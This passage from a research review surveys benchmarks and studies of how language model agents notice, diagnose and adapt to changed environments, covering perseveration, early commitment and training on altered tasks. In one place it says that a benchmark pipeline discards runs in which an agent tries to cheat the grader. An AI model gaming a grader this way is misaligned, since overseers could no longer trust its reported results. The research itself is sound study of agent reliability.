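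The agent would need to repeat only a few probes. The researchers accepted a rule change only if it altered the best action in at least a quarter of ordinary cases. The chance that eight randomly chosen probes would all keep the same best action is therefore at most about 10% (0.75⁸), and for 16 probes it is at most about 1%. The chance of missing the change would be lower still, because a payoff can change even when the best action doesn't.

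Few agents consistently repeated earlier probes to check whether the rule had changed. After the change, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated an average of 16 earlier probes per episode, Gemini-3.8-Flash 10 and GPT-6 Sol 7. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-12B averaged less than one. The instructions probably discouraged repeats, because they tell agents to avoid redundant probes and give repeating the same case as an example. A repeat isn't redundant if the rule may have changed, but an agent that took the instruction literally would give up its best test for a change.

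A model tended to identify the change better in episodes where it repeated more probes. The correlation was 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.25 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Repeating probes may help agents notice a change, or agents may repeat them because they already suspect one.

Older learning algorithms are designed to handle unannounced changes. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a change detector and a schedule that forces it to keep trying every action. When the detector signals a change, the learning algorithm restarts. *DARLING* (2026) goes further by setting aside whole episodes for probing and sending the results only to the detector.

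Scheduled repeats differ from the forced probes in *AdaExploreBench*, where the agent had to probe more but could still choose new cases every time. The failure of that control is therefore weak evidence about scheduled repeats. A harness could save eight early probes, rerun them before each batch and show the agent any differences in the results. If scores then rose, the agents had mainly lacked a good detection routine.

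Noise makes repeated probes less conclusive. If daily takings have a standard deviation of 20 around an average of 100 or 80, the agent would need about nine days of the same policy to separate the new average from the old one by three standard errors. Each of those days might also cost money, so the agent has to choose its probes carefully. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, which deals with control systems such as robots with a weakened joint, picks the probe expected to most reduce the risk of a bad decision per unit of cost.

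### Why reversals are harder to spot

Across all eight models, agents identified 33.5% of replaced factors but only 10.8% of reversed ones. They found the full replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, while the opposite happened in 4.1%.

One GPT-6 Sol episode shows how this can happen even with good evidence. In the production example, a rising output trend was a reason for weaker action before the change and for stronger action after it. GPT-6 Sol compared two cases that differed only in this trend. Authorising overtime, one of the stronger actions, earned −0.08 when the trend was −1 and 0.12 when it was +1, which pointed to the new direction. GPT-6 Sol still treated a steep fall in output as a reason for the strongest action and earned −0.33 on a case where the best choice would have earned 0.50. At the end, it correctly named the replacement factor but gave the old direction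 for the output trend.

The researchers suggest that agents hold on to outdated beliefs, but part of the gap between replacements and reversals comes from the scoring. To get credit for a reversal, an agent must state the direction correctly both before and after the change, while each half of a replacement requires only one correct direction. If that were the only difference and the two answers were independent, Gemini-3.8-Flash, which scored 73.6% on replacements, would score about 54% on reversals. It scored 27.7%, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap for this model.

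The agent may also favour the old rule because it matches common sense. The researchers had a language model give each factor its usual direction and then think of an unusual event that could reverse it. The agent is not told about the event, so it may return to the usual direction because of what it learned in training, not because it gave too much weight to its early results in the episode. Running the same episodes with meaningless factor names would separate the two explanations.

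### Agents that know a change is coming

An agent could miss a change because it wasn't looking for one. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had been told to expect a change. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, contains 43 small grid worlds, such as simple games and simulations of growing plants. The agent first explores a world freely. It then enters a version in which one rule changes at some point, and it has to signal when it has found the change and then choose the exact step at which it happened.

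An answer at the right step, or one step early, earns full marks. Any earlier answer earns nothing. A late answer earns partial credit, about 71% at twice the correct step and almost 20% when it is extremely late.

| Model | Change detection score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% |

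An agent that always answered after the change, however late, would score at least about 20%. Most of these models did no better than that, so either many of their answers must have scored zero or nearly all of them must have come very late. False alarms are one likely reason for the zeros. Another is that the change often depends on the agent's actions. A program that acted at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps only 80% of the time on average, so an agent that explores too little may never see it.

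Each model had one attempt per world, so the differences among the top three mean little. The more notable result is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than o3 in planning (55.8% against 32.6%) but was no better at detecting changes. All six models are much older than the strongest models of December 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

People spent about an eighth of their actions resetting the world and another eighth waiting to see what would happen, while each of the original five models spent less than 7% on the two combined. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people also tended to repeat nearly the same actions, which isolates the effect of whatever they changed. Warrier and colleagues think this helped people learn the rules, but they didn't test it by making models do the same.

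Advance warning still seems to help when a change is easy to look up. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests search agents on recent real-world changes with two kinds of question. The first is about the change itself, and the second is about something that depends on the change but doesn't mention it. Leading agents nearly always found the change with the first kind but often missed it with the second, in many cases because they never checked whether the fact they relied on was still true. More reasoning effort helped mainly because it led agents to check. An agent in a company simulation usually faces the second kind of question.

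### Comparing agents with a statistical detector

*STOCKTAKE* (2026) provides the kind of reference that most simulations lack. Its agents make weekly decisions in an environment with six hidden factors, some of which go through periods of stress. A statistical program receives the same weekly observations and updates the probability of each hidden state. The agent's result is

skill = (*C*_base − *C*_agent) / (*C*_base − *C*_oracle)

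where each *C* is a total cost: that of a simple baseline policy, of the agent, and of the program. If the baseline costs $10,000, the program $6,000 and the agent $8,000, the agent's skill is 0.5. The program can't see the hidden state either, but it does have one advantage, because it knows the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents get only a description in words. A detector that had to estimate them from the data would be a fairer opponent.

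Language models and statistical detectors can also work together. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) tested this on past shifts in the market for US government debt. A language model proposed candidate dates, standard statistical methods searched the data for breaks, and a language model decided which candidates to accept. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in both roles, the proportion of the 26 shifts detected rose from 62% to 100% for one statistical method and from 35% to 85% for another. But finding shifts in a complete record, as this study did, is much easier than spotting them as they happen, and the model's training data may have covered some of the events.

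*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM live on the agent's own behaviour and raises an alarm when that behaviour becomes surprising. This could catch an agent that starts to fail after a shift, but not one that carries on as usual with an outdated plan.

An agent could run the rule on its environment with little help. The daily update needs only simple arithmetic and a maximum function. The calculator in *AdaExploreBench* provides both, and the Hermes harness in MerchantBench lets agents run code. It is harder to choose what to monitor, what value to expect, and how large *k* and *h* should be. An experiment could compare three versions of the same shop: one with no detector, one where the agent can write its own, and one where the harness runs a well-tuned detector and reports its alarms. If only the harness's detector improved the results, the agents could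 use an alarm but couldn't design one. If neither detector did, the problem would be what the agents do after they notice a change.

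## From noticing a change to revising the strategy

An agent recognises a change when it realises that a result doesn't fit what it expected. It still has to find out which assumption has failed (diagnosis) and replace its plan with one that works under the new conditions and serves the same goal (revision).

A task from *When Successful Strategies Fail*, the study by Singh and colleagues, shows that an agent can notice a problem without diagnosing it. The agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO, which normally takes a simple text search. The researchers changed the files' encoding to one that puts a zero byte between the letters, so the search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and decoded the files, then reported the correct counts of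 4, 3 and 8. In another run, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it only repeated the search and then reported that the words weren't there.

Kimi K2.6 got one step further in a task that involved restoring a lost update to a biography. The agent read the file and saw that Git, the version-control program, had automatically kept the old text. But it accepted Git's message that the conflict was resolved and left the old biography in place.

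Researchers used this sequence before applying it to language model agents. Thai, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, describe detecting, characterising and accommodating a change, and test their methods on Monopoly with altered rules. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) makes a similar division but notes that an agent can adapt without explicitly completing the first two steps. For example, an agent that keeps trying alternatives may find one that works without knowing why. Diagnosis can also be partly right, as in *AdaExploreBench*, where agents' accounts of the rules were mostly correct but incomplete.

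### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues built AGNI, an automated pipeline in which GPT-5.5 attempts a task in a computer terminal eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. For each task kept, GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, for example that a command is available, a file has a certain format or the agent may write to a folder. It then proposes small changes that would break one of these assumptions, makes the change and writes a new reference solution.

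AGNI then checks the altered task. The new solution must succeed, which proves the task is still solvable, and the original must fail. GPT-5.5 must also solve the altered task in at least one of eight fresh attempts. AGNI rejects the task if the successful attempts don't respond to the change, or if any attempt tries to cheat the grader. The goal and the standard for success stay the same, and the instructions don't mention the change.

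The final test has 345 pairs of normal and altered tasks, with 140 from ET-eval, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from TB-2. The changes target GPT-5.5's strategies, but other models encountered them too. Across the seven models tested, agents used the altered part of the environment in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs.

### The adaptation gap and what disclosure recovers

The adaptation gap here is success on normal tasks minus success on altered ones. Singh and colleagues add two further measures:

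disclosure gain = success on altered tasks when the instructions describe the change − success without that description

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of normal tasks in ET-eval and 61.9% of altered ones, so its adaptation gap is 32.6 points. If it solved 85% of altered tasks when told about the change, the disclosure gain would be 23.1 points and the recovery fraction 71%. The 85% is illustrative, but the true figure must be between 81.2% and 88.7%, because the models' recovery fractions ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%.

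On ET-eval, the models solved an average of 84.1% of normal tasks but only 53.4% of altered ones, a gap of 30.7 points. The gap was 26.0 points on TB-Lite (63.6% against 37.6%) and 16.5 points on TB-2 (56.2% against 39.8%). The gap was smaller on TB-2 partly because the models solved fewer of its normal tasks. Relative to the success rate on normal tasks, the drop was largest on TB-Lite (41%), followed by ET-eval (37%) and TB-2 (29%).

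The ranking of models also changed. These are the results for five of them on ET-eval:

| Model | Normal tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 points | 66% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.2 points | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 points | 37% |
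| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 points | 49% |

GPT-5.4-mini was the best of these five models on normal tasks but fell well behind Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places. The first reversal calls for some caution because the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the task pairs by difficulty before choosing the final set, which may have given extra weight to changes that are especially hard for that model. The second reversal doesn't have this problem.

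The choice of task pairs also affects the size of the gaps. The researchers deliberately sampled changes of low, medium and high difficulty, so a gap of 30.7 points doesn't mean that ordinary software changes would reduce agents' performance by that much.

On ET-eval, telling agents what had changed, without suggesting a solution, recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap in success. Most of the lost success was therefore within the agents' abilities once they knew about the change. The rest of the gap remained, perhaps because some altered tasks are harder. If an agent kept its old plan after being told about the change, that could also be a clue to the goal it was pursuing.

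Disclosure replaces both recognition and diagnosis, so the recovery fraction can't show which of the two failed. Disclosure also saves the agent the time it would have spent investigating, which may matter in runs limited to 32 turns.

### Where runs fail after recognition

To locate the failures, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the ET-eval runs and mark which steps each agent completed. Two models recognised changes equally often but differed greatly afterwards:

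| Step completed | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 80.6% of runs | 80.0% of runs |
| Diagnosis | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revision | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 lost 24.7 points between recognition and diagnosis and another 8.2 between diagnosis and revision, so roughly three quarters of its failures after recognition were failures to find the cause. A harness alarm that only reports a change would therefore not have given Grok-4.20 the information it most often lacked.

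The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with reasoning turned off, so the difference may come partly from the settings, though probably not entirely, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and adapted well. GPT-5.5 also graded its own runs, with access to the pass or fail results. A revision counted only if it got past the obstacle, so an agent got no credit for trying a sensible new plan that failed.

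Agents that adapted poorly tended to keep repeating the failed approach. GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash all retried a failed approach in 15% to 18% of runs, but they differed in what they did after the first retry. The next step was another retry 50% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6% for Kimi K2.6. It was 45% for Grok-4.20 and 40% for GPT-OSS-120B. A single retry is often sensible, because some errors are temporary. Repeated retries seem to be the more serious problem, though seven models are too few to establish this.

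Agents solved the task less often when they revised their approach without first diagnosing the change. GPT-5.5 solved it 96% of the time when it revised after a diagnosis and 68% of the time when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

Agents can also fail to use helpful information they didn't expect. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, GPT-OSS-120B saw a command described as returning the complete solution in 97.5% of runs and used it in 0.5%.

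Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about their environment. That may be right, but an agent might also avoid a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating. The experiment would be more convincing with useful information that wasn't an answer key, such as a note that a server had moved.

### Changes during a run

AGNI has one major limitation as evidence about regime shifts. The researchers alter each terminal task before the run starts, so the agent has never succeeded with the old approach in that run. It expects a command to work because of what it learned in training. A shop agent on day 61 expects its policy to work because that policy has been profitable for 60 days. An agent could therefore do well on AGNI's tasks and still stick with a previously profitable policy after conditions change.

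*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle changes in the middle of a task. For example, flight prices change while an agent is trying to buy the cheapest ticket. The benchmark has 227 tasks, including some that become impossible, where the agent should tell the user so. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 35.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three common problems. Agents continued with a plan based on the old state, misread the cause of an error, or changed the plan without checking that the new one met every requirement. For instance, an agent might treat a new legal restriction as a technical fault and keep looking for a technical fix. Hui and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred, so it isn't clear which matters most. When they retested four models without the mid-task changes, all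 four did better and their ranking changed, which supports Singh and colleagues' finding that success under normal conditions is a poor guide to adaptation.

These tasks last at most 50 turns, so the old plan still has little time to build up a record of success. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) comes closer to the shop problem. Ye gives agents several groups of tools that do the same job and silently changes which group is reliable during a session. To isolate the effect of the change, Ye also continues a branch of the same session without it. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools, whereas frontier models kept calling them alongside the others. Using several groups at once protects an agent against a shift, but it doesn't show that the agent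 has worked out which group to trust.

### A correct diagnosis and a poor response

*STOCKTAKE* tests agents on a longer task in which conditions shift during the run. An agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, come and go. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and usually takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Each missed sale costs $20. Every week the agent must explain its order in writing. Another language model, which can't see the true state, lists the problems the agent mentions, and the researchers compare this list with the problems actually present.

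The researchers ran four models on 50 versions of the simulation and scored their skill on a scale where 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores warning signs and 1 matches the statistical program described in the previous section.

| Model | Problems named | Average delay | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
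| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The two models that identified problems fastest had the worst results. The researchers conclude that agents mainly fail at choosing a response, and they describe agents ordering both too little and too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified port congestion but stopped ordering by sea. It counted 104 units in transit as available stock, although they were stuck behind the congestion, and its last four weeks began with empty shelves. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. It was still paying for the excess stock after the canal reopened.

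These examples are convincing, but the evidence for the general conclusion is incomplete because the study doesn't report false alarms. An agent that named problems every week would appear to detect them quickly but would also waste money on protection it didn't need. That could explain why the fastest models did worst. This explanation is less likely for Claude Sonnet 5, which lost to the simple rule in ten runs. In the nine of those runs included in the skill scores, about 90% of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. There is no such figure for Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

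The average also makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro look worse than it usually was. It beat the simple rule in more than half of its runs, with a median skill of 0.15, but some of the other runs went badly enough to make its average negative.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar separation in simple grid worlds, where agents sometimes failed because they did not turn the information they had into the right actions. So even a correct statement from a shop agent, such as "demand has fallen because a rival opened", is only weak evidence that its next order will be the right size.

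### More reasoning before each action

If agents fail at diagnosis, more time to reason might help. In AGNI's tests on ET-eval, it clearly helped two of the three models:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Normal tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 85.4% | 41.5% | 44.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | High | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low | 75.0% | 22.2% | 52.8 points |
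| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 84.2% | 35.3% | 48.9 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | None | 83.0% | 65.5% | 17.6 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | Medium | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | High | 91.8% | 70.8% | 21.0 points |

Kimi K2.6 did best on altered tasks at medium effort, and its 3.9-point drop at high effort could be chance. The comparison between models is more informative, because Kimi K2.6 with no reasoning solved more altered tasks than either of the other models did at high effort. More reasoning during a task only partly makes up for a model being worse at adapting.

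More reasoning also had mixed effects in other tests. When Engländer and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its use of the planted solutions rose from 11% to 37% of runs on Terminal-Bench but stayed near zero on AppWorld. In STT-Arena, reasoning modes helped the Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models but made almost no difference to Qwen.

### Training on altered environments

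Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to strengthen behaviour that leads to success on a task. They mostly used GRPO, a standard method, but also tried ECHO, which additionally trains the model to predict the terminal's output. The first two trained models were trained on 8,000 ordinary tasks. The others were trained on the same number, but half were AGNI's altered versions.

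| Training | Normal tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 points | 38% |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points | 49% |
| Half altered, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points | 49% |
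| Both versions, with purpose labels | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 points | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training raised success on both normal and altered tasks but widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Replacing half the training tasks with altered ones reduced the gap to 28.6 points. The gap alone is a poor guide, because the untrained model had a gap nearly as small but solved only 7.1% of altered tasks. Success on altered tasks as a share of success on normal tasks is more informative. It stayed at 20% after ordinary GRPO training and rose to 49% when half the training tasks were altered.

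By this measure, ECHO also improved adaptation, although the researchers group it with the ordinary training that failed to close the gap. An agent that has learned to predict the terminal's output may notice sooner when that output is wrong, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

For the purpose labels in the last row, the agent must mark each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this requirement to the prompt of the model trained on both versions raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%.

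Rewarding particular patterns of labels and commands added little. The best of three reward schemes reached 38.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another scheme rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after a failure, provided it had first used the label for diagnosing or revising. Under this scheme, the agent used one of those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but success on altered tasks fell to 25.1% and the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The reward didn't check whether a diagnosis was correct, so the agent could earn credit without finding the cause of the failure.

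Training on a narrow range of tasks can make agents less flexible. Engländer and colleagues compared a model trained on AppWorld tasks with one trained on a broader set of terminal tasks. With a single attempt per AppWorld task, the narrowly trained model solved 44.2% of tasks and the broadly trained model 34.5%. But with ten attempts per task, the narrowly trained model solved 65.8% and the other 69.0%, which suggests that the narrowly trained model's attempts were less varied.

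Hui and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on successful runs from tasks with mid-task changes, after editing the runs to remove blind retries and add missing checks. Its success rate on STT-Arena rose from 10.6% to 25.1%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 27.2%. Part of the gain came from learning when to stop, since success on impossible tasks rose from 10.0% to 61.1%. The model remained well behind Claude Opus 4.6, although the abstract describes it as outperforming frontier models.

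In each study, a single pipeline produced both the training tasks and the main test tasks. The models may therefore have learned the kinds of change that pipeline tends to create, as well as a general habit of looking for causes. Singh and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source. Training on both versions of each task raised success on altered TB-Lite tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

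## Staying with what paid off early

In the shop with two policies, an agent might stay with policy A after day 60 because A has paid so well until then.

Some language models keep making a choice after it has stopped being rewarded, but in simple tests most of the stronger ones switch within a few trials. There is better evidence that models settle on an option before they know whether it is the best one. Either behavior can keep an agent on policy A, but only the first would show that it overfits to early reward.

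### A version of the claim that a test could refute

Suppose two agents see the same results from day 61 onward, but one earned more from policy A at the start. That agent has overfitted to early reward if it stays with A longer than a sound learner with the same record would. The comparison with a sound learner is necessary because early results are also evidence, and in a stable environment they should count as much as recent ones.

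Perseveration means repeating a choice after it has stopped being rewarded. A few repeats may just be justified caution. Suppose one option gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and there is a 2% chance that the two rates have just swapped. Each failure of the first option is three times as likely if they have, so the probability of a swap rises to 6%, 16%, 36% and then 62% after four failures in a row. An agent that stays through three failures and leaves after the fourth is sensible. If the better option always gives a reward, a single failure proves that something has changed.

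An agent may also stay with an option because it explored too little at the start. It picks one in the first few rounds and never tries the other, even if its choice has never given good rewards.

### How long an old success should last

A standard learning rule from psychology updates the value of the chosen option after every result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

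In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) fitted learning rates to language models' choices, and the average rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.33. Suppose an option has a value of 0.75, its rival has a value of 0.25, and a failure counts as a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.33, the first failure lowers the option's value to 0.75 + 0.33 × (0 − 0.75) = 0.50, and the next two lower it to 0.34 and then 0.23, which is below its rival's. With a learning rate of 0.09, the option takes 12 failures to fall below its rival.

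The next table shows how many failures occur before the option's value drops below 0.25, for different numbers of early successes. The value starts at 0. The option gives a reward of 1 on each of the early tries and no reward after that.

| How the agent learns | After 10 early successes | After 60 early successes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate of 0.09 | 10 | 15 |
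| Equal weight for every result | 31 | 181 |

Early success has a large effect only on the agent that weighs all its results equally. That agent would do well in a world that never changes, but after a shift it would take months to give up what paid off early.

The rule can also trap an agent that doesn't explore. It updates only the option the agent chose, so another option that starts at 0 stays there until the agent tries it. Failures move the old option's value toward 0 but never below it. An agent that always picks the option with the higher value would therefore keep choosing the old option forever, however brief its early success.

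### Card sorting and tempting decks

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a common psychological test of perseveration. The player matches each item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the current rule from feedback on whether each match was right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave 64 rounds of this test to 120 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. Players were told that it would change, but not when.

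DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the human participants, and the other four models did better. Those four made more perseverative errors, in which they kept following the previous rule, than other errors, although GPT-4o's average difference was close to zero. The human participants and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer perseverative errors than other errors.

A perfect player would show the same pattern, so it need not be a sign of stubbornness. Nobody can know that the rule has changed until an answer based on the old rule fails, and that failure counts as perseverative. The player then has two rules left and tries the wrong one half the time. If each card matches the item in only one way, a perfect player would make about six perseverative errors and four others in 64 rounds. The people probably had the opposite pattern because they made more random mistakes. Perseverative errors per rule change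 would be a fairer measure.

The Iowa Gambling Task, which Li and colleagues also used, is closer to a test of early reward. Two of its four card decks offer larger immediate payoffs but are worse in the long run because of occasional large penalties. In the last 10 of 80 rounds, people chose the two better decks 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models 96% to 97%. The payoffs never change in this task, but those four models didn't stay with the decks that looked best at first.

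### When the better option reverses

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results on card sorting. It tested 16 models, including o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a 72-trial version in which the rule changes every 12 trials, whether or not the model has learned it.

| Trials | Correct rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80.0% |
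| 13–24 | Colour | 44.2% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26.0% |
| 37–48 | Shape | 76.4% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47.0% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45.4% |

Models kept returning to shape. They may have overfitted to early reward, since shape was the first rule rewarded. But the card descriptions also put shape first, as in "triangle green 4", so the models may have favoured it from the start. Making colour the first rewarded rule in some runs would separate the two explanations.

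In another *Reflection-Bench* task, one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two probabilities swap after trial 20, halfway through. The five lowest scorers failed to adapt to the swap. Most models stayed after a win and switched after a loss, which is nearly the opposite of perseveration. While the reward probabilities are stable, an agent that strictly follows this habit earns 0.68 per trial on average, less than the 0.80 it would earn by always choosing the better option.

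In a third task, one option always wins and the other always loses, and the two swap every two trials, 20 times. No model found the pattern. An agent that switches after each loss never repeats a losing choice, but it wins only half the time. When shifts recur, an agent that reacts as fast as possible can therefore still do poorly if it doesn't learn when to expect the next one.

People are good at simple reversals. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) tested 32 people and three macaques on a task in which one of two options was always rewarded until the two swapped. The people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices, and the macaques after 71%.

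*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) compared people with newer models on a harder version. On each trial, the player sees one of four nonsense words and answers left or right. The correct answers to all four words reverse without notice every 15 to 32 trials, in a session of up to 320 trials. After one error, a player who understands that the answers reverse together can switch answers for the other three words without testing each one.

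A smaller share of model sessions than human sessions showed this kind of recovery. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and larger open-weight models recovered this way more often than smaller ones. In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classed as showing this recovery, accuracy on the trial after the first error was above 90% for people and about 80% for models. Those two figures are a poor guide to how quickly models usually recover, because Zeng and Wang also used accuracy on that kind of trial to classify the sessions.

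The human lead is probably smaller than it appears. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of their 58 participants for overall accuracy below 80%, but didn't apply that cut-off to the models. They also showed the open-weight models the correct answer to every past trial instead of the models' own choices. A model that kept giving the old answer would still have seen the new correct answers in its history, so this part of the study tests how fast a model picks up a new pattern, not whether it sticks with a choice of its own that used to be correct.

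Perseveration is clearest in models built to imitate or make quick decisions. *CogJev* (2026) tested several on a task in which the better option reverses. Three of them, Jev, Intern and Nox, chose the new better option 37%, 42% and 55% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal, and 85%, 91% and 83% of the time by trials 15 to 19. Four others were still between 43% and 55% at that point, and Minitaur chose the same option on all 800 trials. Minitaur's estimated probability for that option moved between 56% and 93%, so its output responded to the changing results, but never enough to change its choice.

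Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, had a similar problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) ran it 32 times on a reversal task and found only a weak tendency to switch away from the option that had stopped giving rewards. In some runs it never switched, even though its training data included a related task with several reversals.

### Settling before the evidence is in

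Wang, Ward and Zhang had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets, each of which yielded gold with a fixed probability. Each run lasted 100 trials, and there were 200 runs for each combination of payoffs and sampling settings. The models had to answer with a single letter, X or Y, so they could not write out their reasoning.

When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models almost always began with X and then tended to stay on one planet. With the least random settings, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. People in an earlier experiment divided their choices about evenly. But the two planets were equally good, so staying on one did not lower the models' expected reward.

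When planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, models with the same settings earned about 73 or 74 rewards in 100 trials, close to the 75 they would earn on average by always choosing X. Their habit of starting with X helped because X was better. A version in which Y was better would have been a harder and more useful test.

The payoffs never reversed in either version, so the experiment shows early commitment but not perseveration. Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to slow learning and nearly automatic choice of the higher-valued option. This explanation may not fit well. The parameter for how automatic the choice is hit its upper limit of 5 in nearly every condition. If a success counts as 1, an agent at that limit would still choose a planet valued at 0 over one valued at 0.25 about 22% of the time, far more often than DeepSeek or Gemini-2.5 switched. The models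 may simply tend to repeat their last answer, which the fitted rule doesn't include. This possibility also makes the estimated learning rates of 0.09 to 0.33 uncertain.

More randomness didn't produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 switched after 51% of failures on the unequal planets, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50.

Early commitment hurts performance when the options differ and the agent picks a worse one. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers to delegate work to over 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, they typically committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a worse option when the prompt didn't tell them to explore. How much models explore at first may therefore depend partly on the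 prompt, in which case too little exploration would be easier to fix than a general tendency to repeat whatever was rewarded before.

### Reusing what worked in unfamiliar games

Longer games give agents more room to reason and more strategies to try. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden and often odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Agents play each of the five hardest games ten times in a row and each of the others five times, and they complete three such series per game. The researchers also recruited 21 to 30 students for each game.

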